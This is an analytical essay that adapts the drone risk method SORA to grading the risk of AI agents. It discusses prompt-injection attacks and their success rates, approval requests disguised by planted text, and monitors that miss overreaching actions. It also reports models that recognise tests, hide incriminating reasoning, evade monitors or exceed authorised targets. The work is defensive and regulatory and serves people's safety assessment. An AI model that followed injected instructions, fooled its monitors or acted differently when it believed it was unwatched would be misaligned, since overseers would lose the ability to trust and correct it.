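Agent B's class would rise from 6 to 7 if its key also opened the full list of customers' addresses, because a leak would affect many customers and nobody could undo it. The company could bring the class back to 6 by removing the key's access to that one table, and a useful scale should lower the class for changes like this.

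The PocketOS deletion shows how much the grade depends on an accurate account of what the agent can reach. The agent's task was in a test environment, but the agent could reach a token that gave access to the live data of a platform other businesses relied on. Permanent loss of that data would be class 7, but an assessor who graded only the task description could have put the agent in class 1.

Class 8 is for permanent damage to essential services or loss of life. Since death is permanent, any agent that could credibly kill someone falls outside the scheme, however unlikely the death. SORA, by contrast, grades only deaths, and it permits flights that could kill someone as long as they rarely will. It can do this because its formula includes the rate of losing control. The harm class includes no such rate, so an agent that might kill someone once in a thousand years gets the same class as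 one that might do it next week.

### Harms without a common unit

SORA counts only deaths, so a non-fatal injury such as a broken back does not affect the ground risk class. JARUS excludes privacy, environmental and financial harm, and EASA's list of exclusions adds data protection, liability and insurance. The method also leaves out chronic harm, such as that from toxic emissions over time. For damage to critical infrastructure, both bodies recommend a separate assessment with the organisation that runs it. National authorities may consider other harms, including financial loss and disruption to a community, but SORA has no scale for grading them.

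These exclusions matter fairly little in the drone method, because death is the most serious harm a crashing drone is likely to cause. They would matter much more for agents, since a scale that counted only deaths would put Agents A, B and C all in the lowest class.

Once the other harms are included, someone has to decide how they compare. Suppose Agent B could either leak a thousand home addresses or wipe a week of orders. The leak may matter a great deal to a customer who is hiding from a violent former partner, even if it means nothing to most of the others. The lost orders might cost €50,000, which could put a small retailer out of business but would barely affect a large one. People who knew all the facts about both accidents would still disagree about which was worse. An official who doubts a population figure can send someone to count the houses, but no similar count can settle this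 disagreement.

SORA also contains value judgements. JARUS decided that one death per million hours was acceptable, that all deaths among outsiders count equally, and that the target doesn't cover people who agree to take part in an operation. But it made those judgements once, for everyone, and the rest is mostly measurement. In the harm class, every level involves a value judgement. For example, the reach scale puts a power cut and a death on the same level, which governments that differ over the importance of their infrastructure would probably not all accept.

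Money is the obvious candidate for a common unit. Insurers and courts already put prices on lost data and even injuries, and an expected loss in euros per thousand tasks would restore something like SORA's formula. This may be the best approach for Agent C, whose mistakes are mostly financial, but people would dispute the price of a leaked medical record. A scale based on financial loss would also tend to give more protection to people with more to lose.

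Chronic harm is also difficult to grade, because the harm class covers what happens if control is lost, and chronic harm can occur while the company keeps control. Suppose Agent C turns down slightly more requests from customers who write poor English. It stays within its limits all year and no single refusal looks odd, but thousands of people lose a few euros each. An authority would need to look for this kind of harm separately, by comparing outcomes across groups of customers.

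### Sorting with rough grades

A defender of the harm class could reply that an authority can tell that an engineer should examine Agent B before Agent A without measuring harm precisely. Drone regulators have also relied on rough grades, such as the verbal density descriptions in edition 2.0. Edition 2.5 still allows descriptions such as "areas of small farms" where no good map exists, and its air risk class is explicitly qualitative.

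I think this reply works for sorting, except when the sorting depends on adding the scores. Adding works in the drone table because each step in either direction represents roughly a tenfold change in expected deaths, and adding steps on a logarithmic scale is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them. The steps of the harm class have no such meaning. Nobody has shown that going from one team to one organisation is as serious as going from a repairable loss to a permanent one.

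As a result, the sum can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose one agent could permanently erase a person's only copies of twenty years of family photographs. Its reach is 2 and its reversibility is 3, so it is in class 4. Another agent could show a thousand shoppers the wrong delivery date until someone refreshed the page. Its reach is 5 and its reversibility is 1, so it is in class 5. Few people would consider the wrong delivery dates more serious, but an authority following the classes would examine the second agent more closely.

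Changing the weights would fix this example but probably create other problem cases. An authority could set each of the table's 18 entries by judgement rather than by addition, with a worked case for each. That would take longer, but critics could see and challenge each judgement. Several officials could then grade the same applications separately, and the authority could rewrite the entries on which they disagreed most.

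Agent C could do wider damage than Agent A, and its damage would be harder to undo. Agent B could do wider damage than Agent C, and its damage would be at least as hard to undo. Any weighting that treats wider and less reversible harm as worse will therefore rank the three test cases A, C, B, from least to most harmful. An authority can trust the grades in cases like these, but it should compare two agents by hand when one could do wider damage and the other could do damage that is harder to undo.

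## Grading encounters with other people, programs and attackers

A drone can encounter a helicopter even when its crew has full control, so SORA grades risk in the air separately from risk on the ground. Its four air risk classes are based on how often a drone would encounter crewed aircraft, but JARUS does not assign numerical rates to them.

### Traffic in the air

The class depends on whether an airport or heliport is nearby, whether the drone will fly above 500 feet (152 metres), whether air traffic controllers manage the airspace, and whether the land below is urban or rural. In an annex still part of the current edition, JARUS (2019) combines these features into 12 types of airspace. Experts rated the crewed traffic in each type from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

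| Air risk class | Typical airspace | Traffic rating |
|---|---|---|
| a | Reserved for the drone, or generally free of crewed aircraft | 1 |
| b | Uncontrolled, below 500 feet over countryside | 1 |
| c | Below 500 feet over a town; most uncontrolled airspace above 500 feet | 2 or 3 |
| d | Controlled, above 500 feet or around an airport | 4 or 5 |

The method's target is fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly keep clear of each other by looking out (usually uncontrolled airspace), and one per billion where controllers keep aircraft apart. JARUS treats every collision with a crewed aircraft as catastrophic. It makes no allowance for a drone that would break up easily or for the chance that the other pilot dodges it, and it leaves out collisions between two drones.

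A single drone would have to fly non-stop for more than 1,100 years to complete 10 million hours. No operator can therefore prove from its own record that it meets even the looser target, so operators have to rely on traffic data and equipment tests.

### Before take-off and in flight

An operator can lower the risk of a collision at two stages. Strategic measures come before take-off and reduce the number of encounters. For example, the operator might plan to keep to a quiet edge of an airport's airspace or fly at 3 a.m. If the operator can show that traffic there matches a rating of 3 or 4, and the authority agrees, a class d flight around an airport drops to c. With a rating of 1 or 2, it drops to b. In Britain, the CAA's *Annex C* also counts measures that control which types of crewed aircraft the drone may meet.

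Other strategic measures are common rules, such as flight corridors and rights of way. An operator can't claim credit for rules it invents, because such rules work only if everyone in the airspace follows them.

An authority can also raise the class. In one of JARUS's examples, an operator surveys a forest for beetles in class b airspace near an airport. The airport then hosts an airshow, and the authority raises the class to d for that week. The operator must either equip the drone for class d or stop flying until the show ends.

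Tactical measures deal with the encounters that remain once the drone is in the air. When the pilot can see the drone, watching for other aircraft and moving out of the way is usually enough. For flights beyond the pilot's sight, a companion annex by JARUS (2019) divides this task into five functions: detect, decide, command, execute and feedback.

Suppose the forest drone flies beyond sight in class b. The operator should be able to detect about half of the aircraft that come close enough to pose a risk, perhaps with an online tracking service. The operator also needs a written rule for when to act, such as "descend if an aircraft crosses this line". The drone must respond within five seconds of the pilot's command and be able to descend to about treetop height in less than a minute. Throughout, the pilot needs updated positions for the other aircraft about every five seconds to see whether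 the manoeuvre is working.

In class c, the operator should detect about 90% of aircraft, the pilot must be able to decide within five seconds of a warning, and the drone must respond within three. Class d requires a system built to a recognised aviation standard. After avoidance, at most 66% of the original collision risk may remain in class b, 33% in class c and 10% in class d.

### An exposure class for agents

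An agent can also go wrong because of what it encounters, even if its own software works as designed. The exposure class below grades an agent's contact with outsiders and untrusted material. It is another illustration made for this reference, not an existing scheme.

| Exposure class | What the agent meets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Closed inputs and no outsiders | Agent A, coding in a disposable copy |
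| b | Vetted inputs from known parties | An agent that files invoices from approved suppliers |
| c | Open web pages or messages from strangers | Agent B, reading public bug reports |
| d | Strangers or other agents with a motive to manipulate it | Agent C, paying refunds |

The riskiest input determines an agent's class, even if the agent rarely sees it. Agent A is in class a only if the company has written or checked everything in the copy. If the agent downloads software packages from the internet as it works, it is reading strangers' text and belongs in class c.

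Agent C is in class d because anyone who talks it into an undeserved refund gets money. Most people who report a bug to Agent B want it fixed, so class c seems right. But if people learned that Agent B could read customers' addresses, some strangers would have a reason to manipulate it, and the company would have to regrade it as d.

SORA can grade the number of people under a drone's flight path separately from the number of aircraft overhead, because the two have little to do with each other. An agent's harm and exposure classes are harder to separate. More valuable access makes an attack more rewarding, so a rise in the harm class can push up the exposure class too.

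### Text that the agent takes as an order

The main reason to grade exposure is prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads acts as an instruction. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and nothing in the stream reliably marks which parts it should follow. A stranger could therefore file a bug report containing a request to Agent B, and Agent B might carry it out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes prompt injection as a fundamental, unsolved weakness of all large language models.

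In a direct attack, the user types the hostile instruction, while in an indirect attack, the attacker plants it in something the agent will read later, such as an email, web page or file. Indirect attacks were the harder problem in OpenAI's own tests, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The strongest version of GPT-5.6 failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks generated by an automated attacker, but on 3.77% of indirect ones.

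The largest public test of indirect attacks among these sources was a competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each of the 41 scenarios gave the agent an ordinary job, such as checking an inbox for urgent messages, and let the attacker write one piece of the material the agent would read. To win, the attacker had to get the agent to take a specified harmful action, such as marking a contract deadline as read. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to conceal what had happened.

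Attacks succeeded against every model tested, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

The real risk could be lower or higher than these rates suggest. The competitors could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers usually wouldn't, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the averages include novices' failures, and a few skilled people had a large share of the successes. Successes also kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

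### What repeated attempts do

A company may care more about whether a determined attacker eventually gets through. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with a fixed attack and then with up to 64 attempts by an attack that could adapt to the agent. The last column below, calculated for comparison, shows how many tasks the attacker would have succeeded on if each of the 64 attempts had the same chance of success as the fixed attack.

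| Agent's model | Fixed attack | Up to 64 revised attempts | Expected from repetition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 32% |

The other four models ended between 78% and 96%. An authority that relied on the fixed attacks would have ranked Kimi K2 as safer than Sonnet 5, although revised attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 about three times as often. The calculation would not have corrected this error, because its result is far too low for Kimi K2 and far too high for Sonnet 5.

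An attack's success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. Revised attacks made Sonnet 5 give a false or manipulated answer in 41% of the relevant tasks, but made it change something in an application in only 8%. For Kimi K2, the figures were 97% and 91%.

An attack's chance of success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. But for the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that single attempts in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards. The two coding tests may have used different attacks, but the Opus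 4.6 result would have been a poor basis for assuming that coding agents were safe.

There is also evidence that models are getting better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic later called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark of indirect attacks.

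The result for Opus 5 is impressive, and an authority should give it some weight. But by the usual statistical rule of thumb, zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. That figure assumes the scenarios are a fair sample of what the agent will meet, which they may not be. Anthropic says human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks, and future attackers may be more inventive than past ones. *Bad Memory* (2026) cites earlier work in which attackers who studied 12 published defences got past them more than 90% of the time.

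### Aircraft don't look for drones

Helicopter pilots don't want to hit drones. They choose their routes based on the weather, the job and the rules of the air, none of which change because a drone operator has bought a better detector. Last year's traffic is therefore a decent guide to this year's, and when it isn't, as with the airshow, the authority usually knows in advance.

Attackers can choose their targets. In an example with invented numbers, Agent C handles 10,000 requests a month, one request in 1,000 contains an attack, and 3% of attacks succeed. The company would pay about one bad refund every three months, which it might reasonably accept. Then someone posts an attack wording that works half the time, and one request in ten uses it. The company now pays 500 bad refunds a month, which it could not have predicted from the agent's earlier record.

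Such wording may also work on agents from more than one company. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against several model families. One attack can hit thousands of agents in an afternoon, whereas a crewed aircraft can collide with only one drone at a time.

Tactical defences have the same problem. A drone operator who detects 90% of aircraft has removed most of the danger, because pilots don't try to avoid detection. A filter that catches 90% of known attacks on an agent may be worth much less, because attackers can keep rewriting their text until it gets through. JARUS has a mild version of this problem, since a drone that finds aircraft by their transponders can't detect one without a transponder. The operator therefore has to know what equipment local aircraft carry.

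An encounter can also affect an agent's later jobs. A drone is unchanged after passing a helicopter, but an agent with a lasting memory may store hostile text and act on it later. *Bad Memory* notes that earlier studies treated an attack as succeeding or failing within a single session. An agent that works on vetted documents today but remembers web pages it read last week should probably keep the class it had then.

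The exposure class seems useful even without predicting attacks, because it ranks opportunities for attack, which depend mostly on the agent's design. Agent A, for example, has no contact with strangers, however clever they become. This suggests that an authority should use the class to decide how much protection an agent needs, without attaching a rate of successful attacks to each letter. The authority could still copy the airshow rule. If a new attack on refund agents began to circulate, it could tell companies to add a human check or suspend the agents until they had a fix.

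### Taking away one of three powers

A company can also reduce the danger without knowing what the next attack will be. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a single session: it processes untrusted inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, through a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta intends the rule to last until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

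For example, an attacker might send an email assistant a spam message telling it to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. If the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, it never sees the instruction. If it has no access to the real inbox, it has nothing worth stealing. If a person must approve each outgoing email, that person can block the theft. In the last two cases the assistant may be just as easy to fool, but the attacker gains much less by fooling it.

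Each option makes the agent less useful. Meta's example travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, so it must ask before every booking or deposit. A research assistant that browses freely has to work in a sealed browser without the user's logins. A coding agent with access to a company's live systems can read only material filtered to trusted authors, and people have to review whatever the filter blocks by mistake. Meta accepts that some popular uses won't fit, such as background jobs where stopping to ask a person would defeat the purpose. It gives no figures for the attacks prevented or the work lost.

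Agent B has all three properties, since it reads strangers' reports, opens the live database and changes rows. Its company could split the job between two agents. The first would read each report and fill in a form with an order number and a fault chosen from a fixed list. The second would see only the form and make the repair. A hostile report could still cause the wrong repair to the wrong order, but instructions written in the report would no longer reach the agent that changes the database. A customer with an unusual fault that isn't on the list would have to wait for an engineer.

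The company could instead have an engineer approve each repair, but Meta warns that users may confirm things blindly. In the *BrowseSafe++* results, models that resisted taking harmful actions were still fairly easy to manipulate into giving bad answers. A tired engineer might approve a bad answer that looked like a sensible repair.

Agent C is harder to fix because its job is to deal with strangers and pay them. The company can limit the agent's access to the order under discussion, and have the payment system check that the customer paid for the order and hasn't already had a refund. Those checks would stop a hijacked agent from paying people who never bought anything. Neither the checks nor a human clerk reading the same message could establish whether a vase really arrived broken.

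## Credit for safeguards, and proof that they work

In step 3 of SORA, the operator can lower the ground risk class by showing that fewer people would be in the drone's way or that the impact would be less deadly. JARUS recognises four kinds of safeguard, and the credit for each depends on its robustness.

| Safeguard | Low robustness | Medium robustness | High robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltering | −1 | −2 | Not available |
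| Operational restrictions | Not available | −1 | −2 |
| Ground observation | −1 | Not available | Not available |
| Softer impact | Not available | −1 | −2 |

For sheltering, EASA relies on a review that found people generally spend at most 10% of their time outdoors. It expects drones under 25 kg not to penetrate buildings, with exceptions such as tents and glass roofs. To earn two points, the operator must also restrict flights to certain hours, such as nighttime, and show that even more people will be indoors then.

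Operational restrictions reduce the number of people below by limiting when and where the drone flies, for example by having it cross a market square when it isn't crowded. With ground observation, the crew watches nearly all the ground on the route and steers away from anyone it sees. A parachute or a frame that breaks up easily softens the impact. To earn two points, such a device must cut the risk by about 99% and, if it needs triggering, trigger automatically.

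EASA doesn't let an operator count the same precaution twice. An operator that earns two points for sheltering because it flies at night can't also earn points for operational restrictions, since both claims could rely on the streets being empty.

### Why one class takes a tenfold cut

Because most rows of the ground risk table are a factor of ten apart, removing 90% of the people at risk moves a flight up one row, and removing 99% moves it up two. JARUS also lets the authority accept combinations of smaller measures. Three independent measures that each halve the risk cut it to an eighth, just short of the tenfold reduction needed for one class. A fourth measure would cut it to a sixteenth, which is enough.

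Sheltering, restrictions and observation can't take the class below that of ground closed to outsiders. Suppose a 1-metre drone flies over countryside with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, which is class 3. One point for sheltering and two for restrictions would bring it to 0, but the class stops at 1. These measures work by taking people out of danger, and they can't leave fewer people at risk than an area that outsiders may not enter. A parachute instead protects whoever the drone hits, so JARUS doesn't apply this floor to it. (EASA's annex states the floor more broadly, for the class as a whole.)

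A safeguard can also create a new problem. If the surveyor's drone opens a parachute at 150 metres, it may come down more gently but drift further. EASA calculates the drift by adding the distance covered while the parachute opens to the distance the wind carries the drone as it descends. With a one-second opening, a descent at 5 metres per second and a wind of 8 metres per second, the drone could land 265 metres away, so the surveyor would need a much wider buffer than the usual 150 metres. If the wider buffer included a denser neighbourhood, the class could rise again and cancel the credit.

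### Integrity and assurance

A safeguard's robustness is the lower of its integrity and its assurance. Integrity is how much the safeguard reduces risk when it works as claimed, and assurance is how certain it is that the operator has achieved that integrity.

| | Low assurance | Medium assurance | High assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low integrity | Low | Low | Low |
| Medium integrity | Low | Medium | Medium |
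| High integrity | Low | Medium | High |

At low assurance, the operator declares that the safeguard works. The operator should already have any necessary evidence, but sends it to the authority only on request. At medium assurance, the operator supplies evidence, usually from tests or past operations. At high assurance, a competent third party, which may be the authority itself, verifies the claim.

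Suppose a parachute would prevent 99 deaths in 100. If the operator offers only a declaration, the robustness is low and the operator gets no credit, no matter how effective they claim the parachute is. They would get one point for test results and two for verification by EASA.

This part of SORA could transfer to agents almost unchanged, but the medium level would need to be stricter. At that level, JARUS asks the authority to check the operator's statement and confirm that the supporting evidence exists. That may be enough for a parachute, because engineers broadly agree on how to drop-test one. A company testing an agent has far more freedom to choose easy tasks, so an authority would need to examine the test itself.

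### Four safeguards for Agent B

Agent B starts in harm class 6, both because it could permanently destroy its company's records and because it could disrupt many customers' orders. Suppose the company offers four safeguards: a backup, an engineer's approval for risky changes, a spending cap and a monitoring program.

A fair test for each safeguard is whether it would stop or undo nine out of ten faults that would otherwise cause the graded harm. A safeguard that passes could lower the class by one. That credit follows from the arithmetic in the drone table, but it is only a convention in the harm class, whose steps aren't tenfold.

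The backup is the best candidate for credit, provided the company stores it where Agent B's key can't be used to access it, which PocketOS failed to do. The company also has to practise restoring the data, since an untested backup may be incomplete. About 30 successful restorations in a row would be good evidence that restoring the data works at least nine times in ten.

The speed of a safeguard also matters. A backup that takes three days to restore would save the company's records, but customers would still miss deliveries, and that disruption alone keeps Agent B in class 6. If the company could restore the orders before anyone noticed, Agent B would fall to class 5.

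A backup protects much less against slow damage. If Agent B wrongly corrects a few rows a day, each new backup copies the errors. A company that keeps backups for seven days and notices the problem on the tenth day has no clean copy left. No backup can undo a leak either, so if the key also gave access to customers' addresses, Agent B would stay in class 7 however good the backup was.

The spending cap is very reliable, because the billing system enforces it whatever the agent tries. But it limits Agent B's computing costs, which have little to do with lost orders, so it earns no credit here. EASA likewise gives no credit for a drone safeguard that works but doesn't reduce the danger to people on the ground.

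A cap is much more useful for Agent C. Ten thousand wrong refunds of €30 would cost €300,000, while a cap of €3,000 a day would limit the loss to 1% of that if the company noticed on the same day. But Agent C is in harm class 3 on the assumption that the payment system stops a run of bad refunds, so the company can't claim a further reduction for the same cap.

### How carefully people approve requests

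An engineer's approval earns one class only if the engineer catches nine out of ten harmful requests. Recent evidence gives little reason to assume that engineers do. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 93% of its permission requests. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them were probably still watching the work as a whole.

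A 93% approval rate could come from careful or careless review. If almost every request is harmless, a careful reviewer should approve almost every one. But a reviewer who rejected 7% of requests at random would have the same approval rate and would stop only 7% of the harmful ones. Telling the two apart requires knowing which requests were harmful.

Agent B's company could find out by slipping harmful requests into the engineer's normal queue and blocking any the engineer approves. If the engineer caught 30 out of 30, the company could reasonably claim a tenfold cut. The test should run without warning and at the normal workload, because someone who reviews three requests a day may be much more careful than someone who reviews 300.

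Attackers can also target the reviewer. In September 2025 the security firm Checkmarx described an attack it called "lies in the loop", in which planted text leads a coding agent to show its user a misleading approval request. The request can hide a dangerous command out of sight below a long, harmless-looking explanation. Agent B's company could reduce this danger by having the database generate the request. "Delete 14,200 rows from the orders table" is hard to misread, and neither the agent nor an attacker would control the wording.

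### Monitoring by software

A monitoring program doesn't get tired, and it can check every action before the database carries it out. Anthropic built one to replace some of its users' approvals, and reports in the same article that it missed 17% of the real overreaching actions in its test. Catching the other 83% cuts the risk about sixfold, which is useful but less than a full class.

A monitor that works on one model may also do worse on the next. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its GPT-6 Astra is better at hiding than earlier models. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review of OpenAI's safety report, points out that the model can keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning and evade internal monitors on sabotage tasks. For Agent B, a monitor that checks the commands reaching the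 database would be safer than one that relies on the agent's account of its plans. The company would still have to retest the monitor whenever the model changed.

### When safeguards fail together

Suppose the engineer and the monitor each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same request only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), and the pair deserves two classes. In general, the chance that both fail is the chance that one fails multiplied by the chance that the other fails given that the first has failed, and this second chance can be much higher than 10%.

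Suppose 5% of harmful requests look so much like ordinary repairs that the engineer and the monitor always miss them. Each also misses about 5.3% of the rest, so each misses 10% in total. Together they miss the 5% plus a small share of the rest, or about 5.3% of all harmful requests. The second safeguard has roughly halved the risk instead of cutting it tenfold. A third safeguard with the same blind spot would lower the total only to 5.0%.

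EASA's rule is that no single failure should both cause a loss of control and make the parachute less effective. If the motors and the parachute's trigger share a battery, for instance, a flat battery makes the drone fall and stops the parachute from opening.

The equivalent for Agent B is anything that can defeat several safeguards at once. The simplest example is a key that opens both the database and the backup store. A bug report that tricks the agent might also be worded to reassure the engineer, and the same trick may work on a monitor built on the same model as Agent B. The backup and the engineer are less likely to fail together, because wording that fools an engineer has no effect on a copy of the data in a separate store. An authority could reasonably multiply their effects, but it should want a specific reason before doing the same for two safeguards that both read the agent's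 text.

### Counting failure-free trials

A test without failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of trials, its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−*pn*). That chance drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so about 3/*p* trials without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below *p*. Each failure during the test raises the number of trials required.

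| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The 95% also applies only to a single test. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 tasks has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. If a company tested twenty such agents, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed, and the company could submit only that result. An authority should therefore ask companies to register each test before it starts and to report every result.

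EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) applies the same calculation to drones. The designer can fly the drone for a set number of hours without losing control, instead of proving safety from the details of the design. The current guidance sets this at 30 hours for SAIL I, 300 for SAIL II and 3,000 for SAIL III.

EASA describes the method as infeasible at SAIL IV and above, although it accepts the method at SAIL IV in its tables for operating procedures and crew coordination. In Britain, the CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E* lists 30,000 hours for SAIL IV. Flying non-stop, one drone would take almost three and a half years to complete them, and a fleet of ten would take about four months.

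The hours count only under strict conditions. The designer must freeze the drone's configuration before the first test flight. The flights must cover the full range of intended conditions, including the extremes, and follow the procedures operators will use. EASA also wants the tests to allow for pilots with limited experience. If something fails, the designer must find the cause, and a change to the design may invalidate the hours already flown or, in extreme cases, force the designer to start again.

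### What the same trials show about an agent

A company can run thousands of agent trials at once, each in its own copy of the database, so 30,000 trials might take a day rather than years. But the calculation holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the work the agent will do. If the company runs each of 300 bug reports 100 times, it has 30,000 trials but only 300 different problems. If the agent handles the same report in much the same way each time, the result supports a failure rate of about 1 in 100.

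An average can also hide a high failure rate on the most dangerous tasks. Suppose one job in 5,000 requires Agent B to restructure a table, and it fails at one in ten of those. A test of 30,000 typical jobs would include about six restructurings, with a 53% chance that all six succeeded. These failures would add up to an overall rate of only 1 in 50,000, well below the limit, but they would all occur on the job most likely to destroy data. Cuneo and colleagues warn that an overall accuracy score can obscure a small but unacceptable set of errors. The company should therefore set a separate target for each dangerous kind of job. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 for restructuring would take about 300 restructurings without a failure.

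Even for drones, the CAA warns that hours of operation don't allow an accurate analysis of some systems based on software or onboard electronics. It recommends other methods for these systems, such as model checking, which examines the states a program can reach. A company could use model checking on the rules that determine what Agent B's key opens, but no comparable method yet exists for the large language model that determines what Agent B tries to do.

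### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drone, an AI model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as invented company names or an oddly convenient chance to misbehave, and act more carefully than it would in real use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, includes findings on this kind of awareness. It also has a section on "verbalized metagaming", meaning that a model's written reasoning turns to how its work will be graded or rewarded.

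Suppose an agent recognises 90% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Of 30,000 clean trials, only 3,000 show how it behaves when it believes the work is real, and they support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. The company can't easily correct for this, because it doesn't know what percentage of tests the agent recognises. Writing "this looks like a test" shows that the agent has recognised one, but it may recognise others without writing anything.

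An agent that recognizes a task as artificial might still do what it would have done anyway. A company can check for a difference by giving the agent pairs of tasks that are identical except for the clues that it is being tested. A large difference in behavior would be a serious warning, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring, since the company may have missed some of the clues.

OpenAI built a test of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. This large improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a 0% score doesn't rule out occasional failures. Zero failures in 100 trials would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.3%.

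OpenAI makes a similar point in the system card, which it updated six days after publication to add that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to weigh the results alongside the remaining failures, the signs that the model recognises tests and the limits of monitoring. An authority should read a supplier's test scores with the same caution.

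### Evidence from real use

One reply to these problems is to rely more on the agent's record on real tasks at work. EASA already allows something similar for drones. For example, an operator with a SAIL II authorisation might fly over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without a loss of control, it could get permission to fly over areas with up to 5,000, under otherwise identical conditions. It must also show that the denser areas bring no new hazards, or that it has dealt with them.

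Agent B could start by suggesting repairs for an engineer to carry out. After a long enough clean record, the company could let it correct 10 rows without approval, and later 100. A higher row limit mostly adds more of the same danger, as flying a drone over a denser suburb does. Permission to send email would add a new hazard, and a clean record of database repairs would be almost no evidence that the agent could handle it safely.

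Real use produces evidence slowly, however. If Agent B handles 40 reports a day, it will need about two years to complete 30,000. Failures may also go unnoticed, because a wrongly corrected stock figure is less obvious than a crashed drone and can sit in a database for months. If the company notices only half of its agent's failures, 30,000 apparently clean jobs support a failure rate of 1 in 5,000, not 1 in 10,000. The company should therefore have someone check a random sample of finished jobs in detail.

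Companies could build evidence faster by pooling their records. EASA lets an authority combine flight hours from different operators if their drones, procedures and training are equivalent. A popular model might complete millions of tasks a week, but each company gives it different tools, instructions and permissions. Pooling would therefore probably work best for standard products, such as a refund agent that a supplier sells to hundreds of shops with the same settings.

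### Approval after a change

An agent's record starts again each time its model is updated. If the supplier replaces Agent B's model every two months, the agent completes only about 2,400 jobs on each version. Even a perfect record on those jobs would rule out only failure rates of 1 in 800 or higher.

Cuneo and colleagues propose a new evaluation before any material change, and would accept earlier results only while the conditions under which they were obtained still hold. A new model, a new tool, wider permissions or a new source of documents should count as material. Correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions probably shouldn't. The company should still run a short set of standard tests after such a correction, because small changes in wording can have surprising effects.

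Drone designers can sometimes show that a change doesn't affect earlier results. A new paint colour, for example, doesn't affect the motors. A model supplier will find this much harder, because nobody can reliably trace how retraining will change a model's behaviour on a particular job. It is safer for Agent B's company to stay on a fixed version of the model until the replacement passes its tests. Its contract would have to guarantee access to the old version for that long.

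However, if the update fixes a weakness that attackers already exploit, waiting for 30,000 trials could be more dangerous than switching. An authority could allow urgent updates on condition that the agent works within tighter limits until the tests are complete. For example, Agent B might go back to only suggesting repairs for a week.

### Safety cases

Trials don't have to be the only proof that safeguards work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. SORA ends with something close to a safety case, a portfolio in which the operator gives the authority its "claims, arguments and evidence."

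For Agent B, the main claim might be that the agent will not permanently destroy the company's order records. The company could argue that the agent's key can't open the backup store, and that the backup can restore any order from the past 60 days. As evidence, the company could show that the store rejected the key in a test and that 30 restorations succeeded. It would also need to show that someone would notice missing or altered orders within 60 days.

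This kind of argument avoids much of the problem of agents recognizing tests. The backup store rejects the wrong key whether or not the agent thinks it is in a test, so the company doesn't have to prove that the agent would never try to delete the backups. The evidence would also remain valid after a model update, as long as the key and the store stayed the same. The company would still need trials for claims that depend on the agent's judgement, such as whether its repairs are correct.

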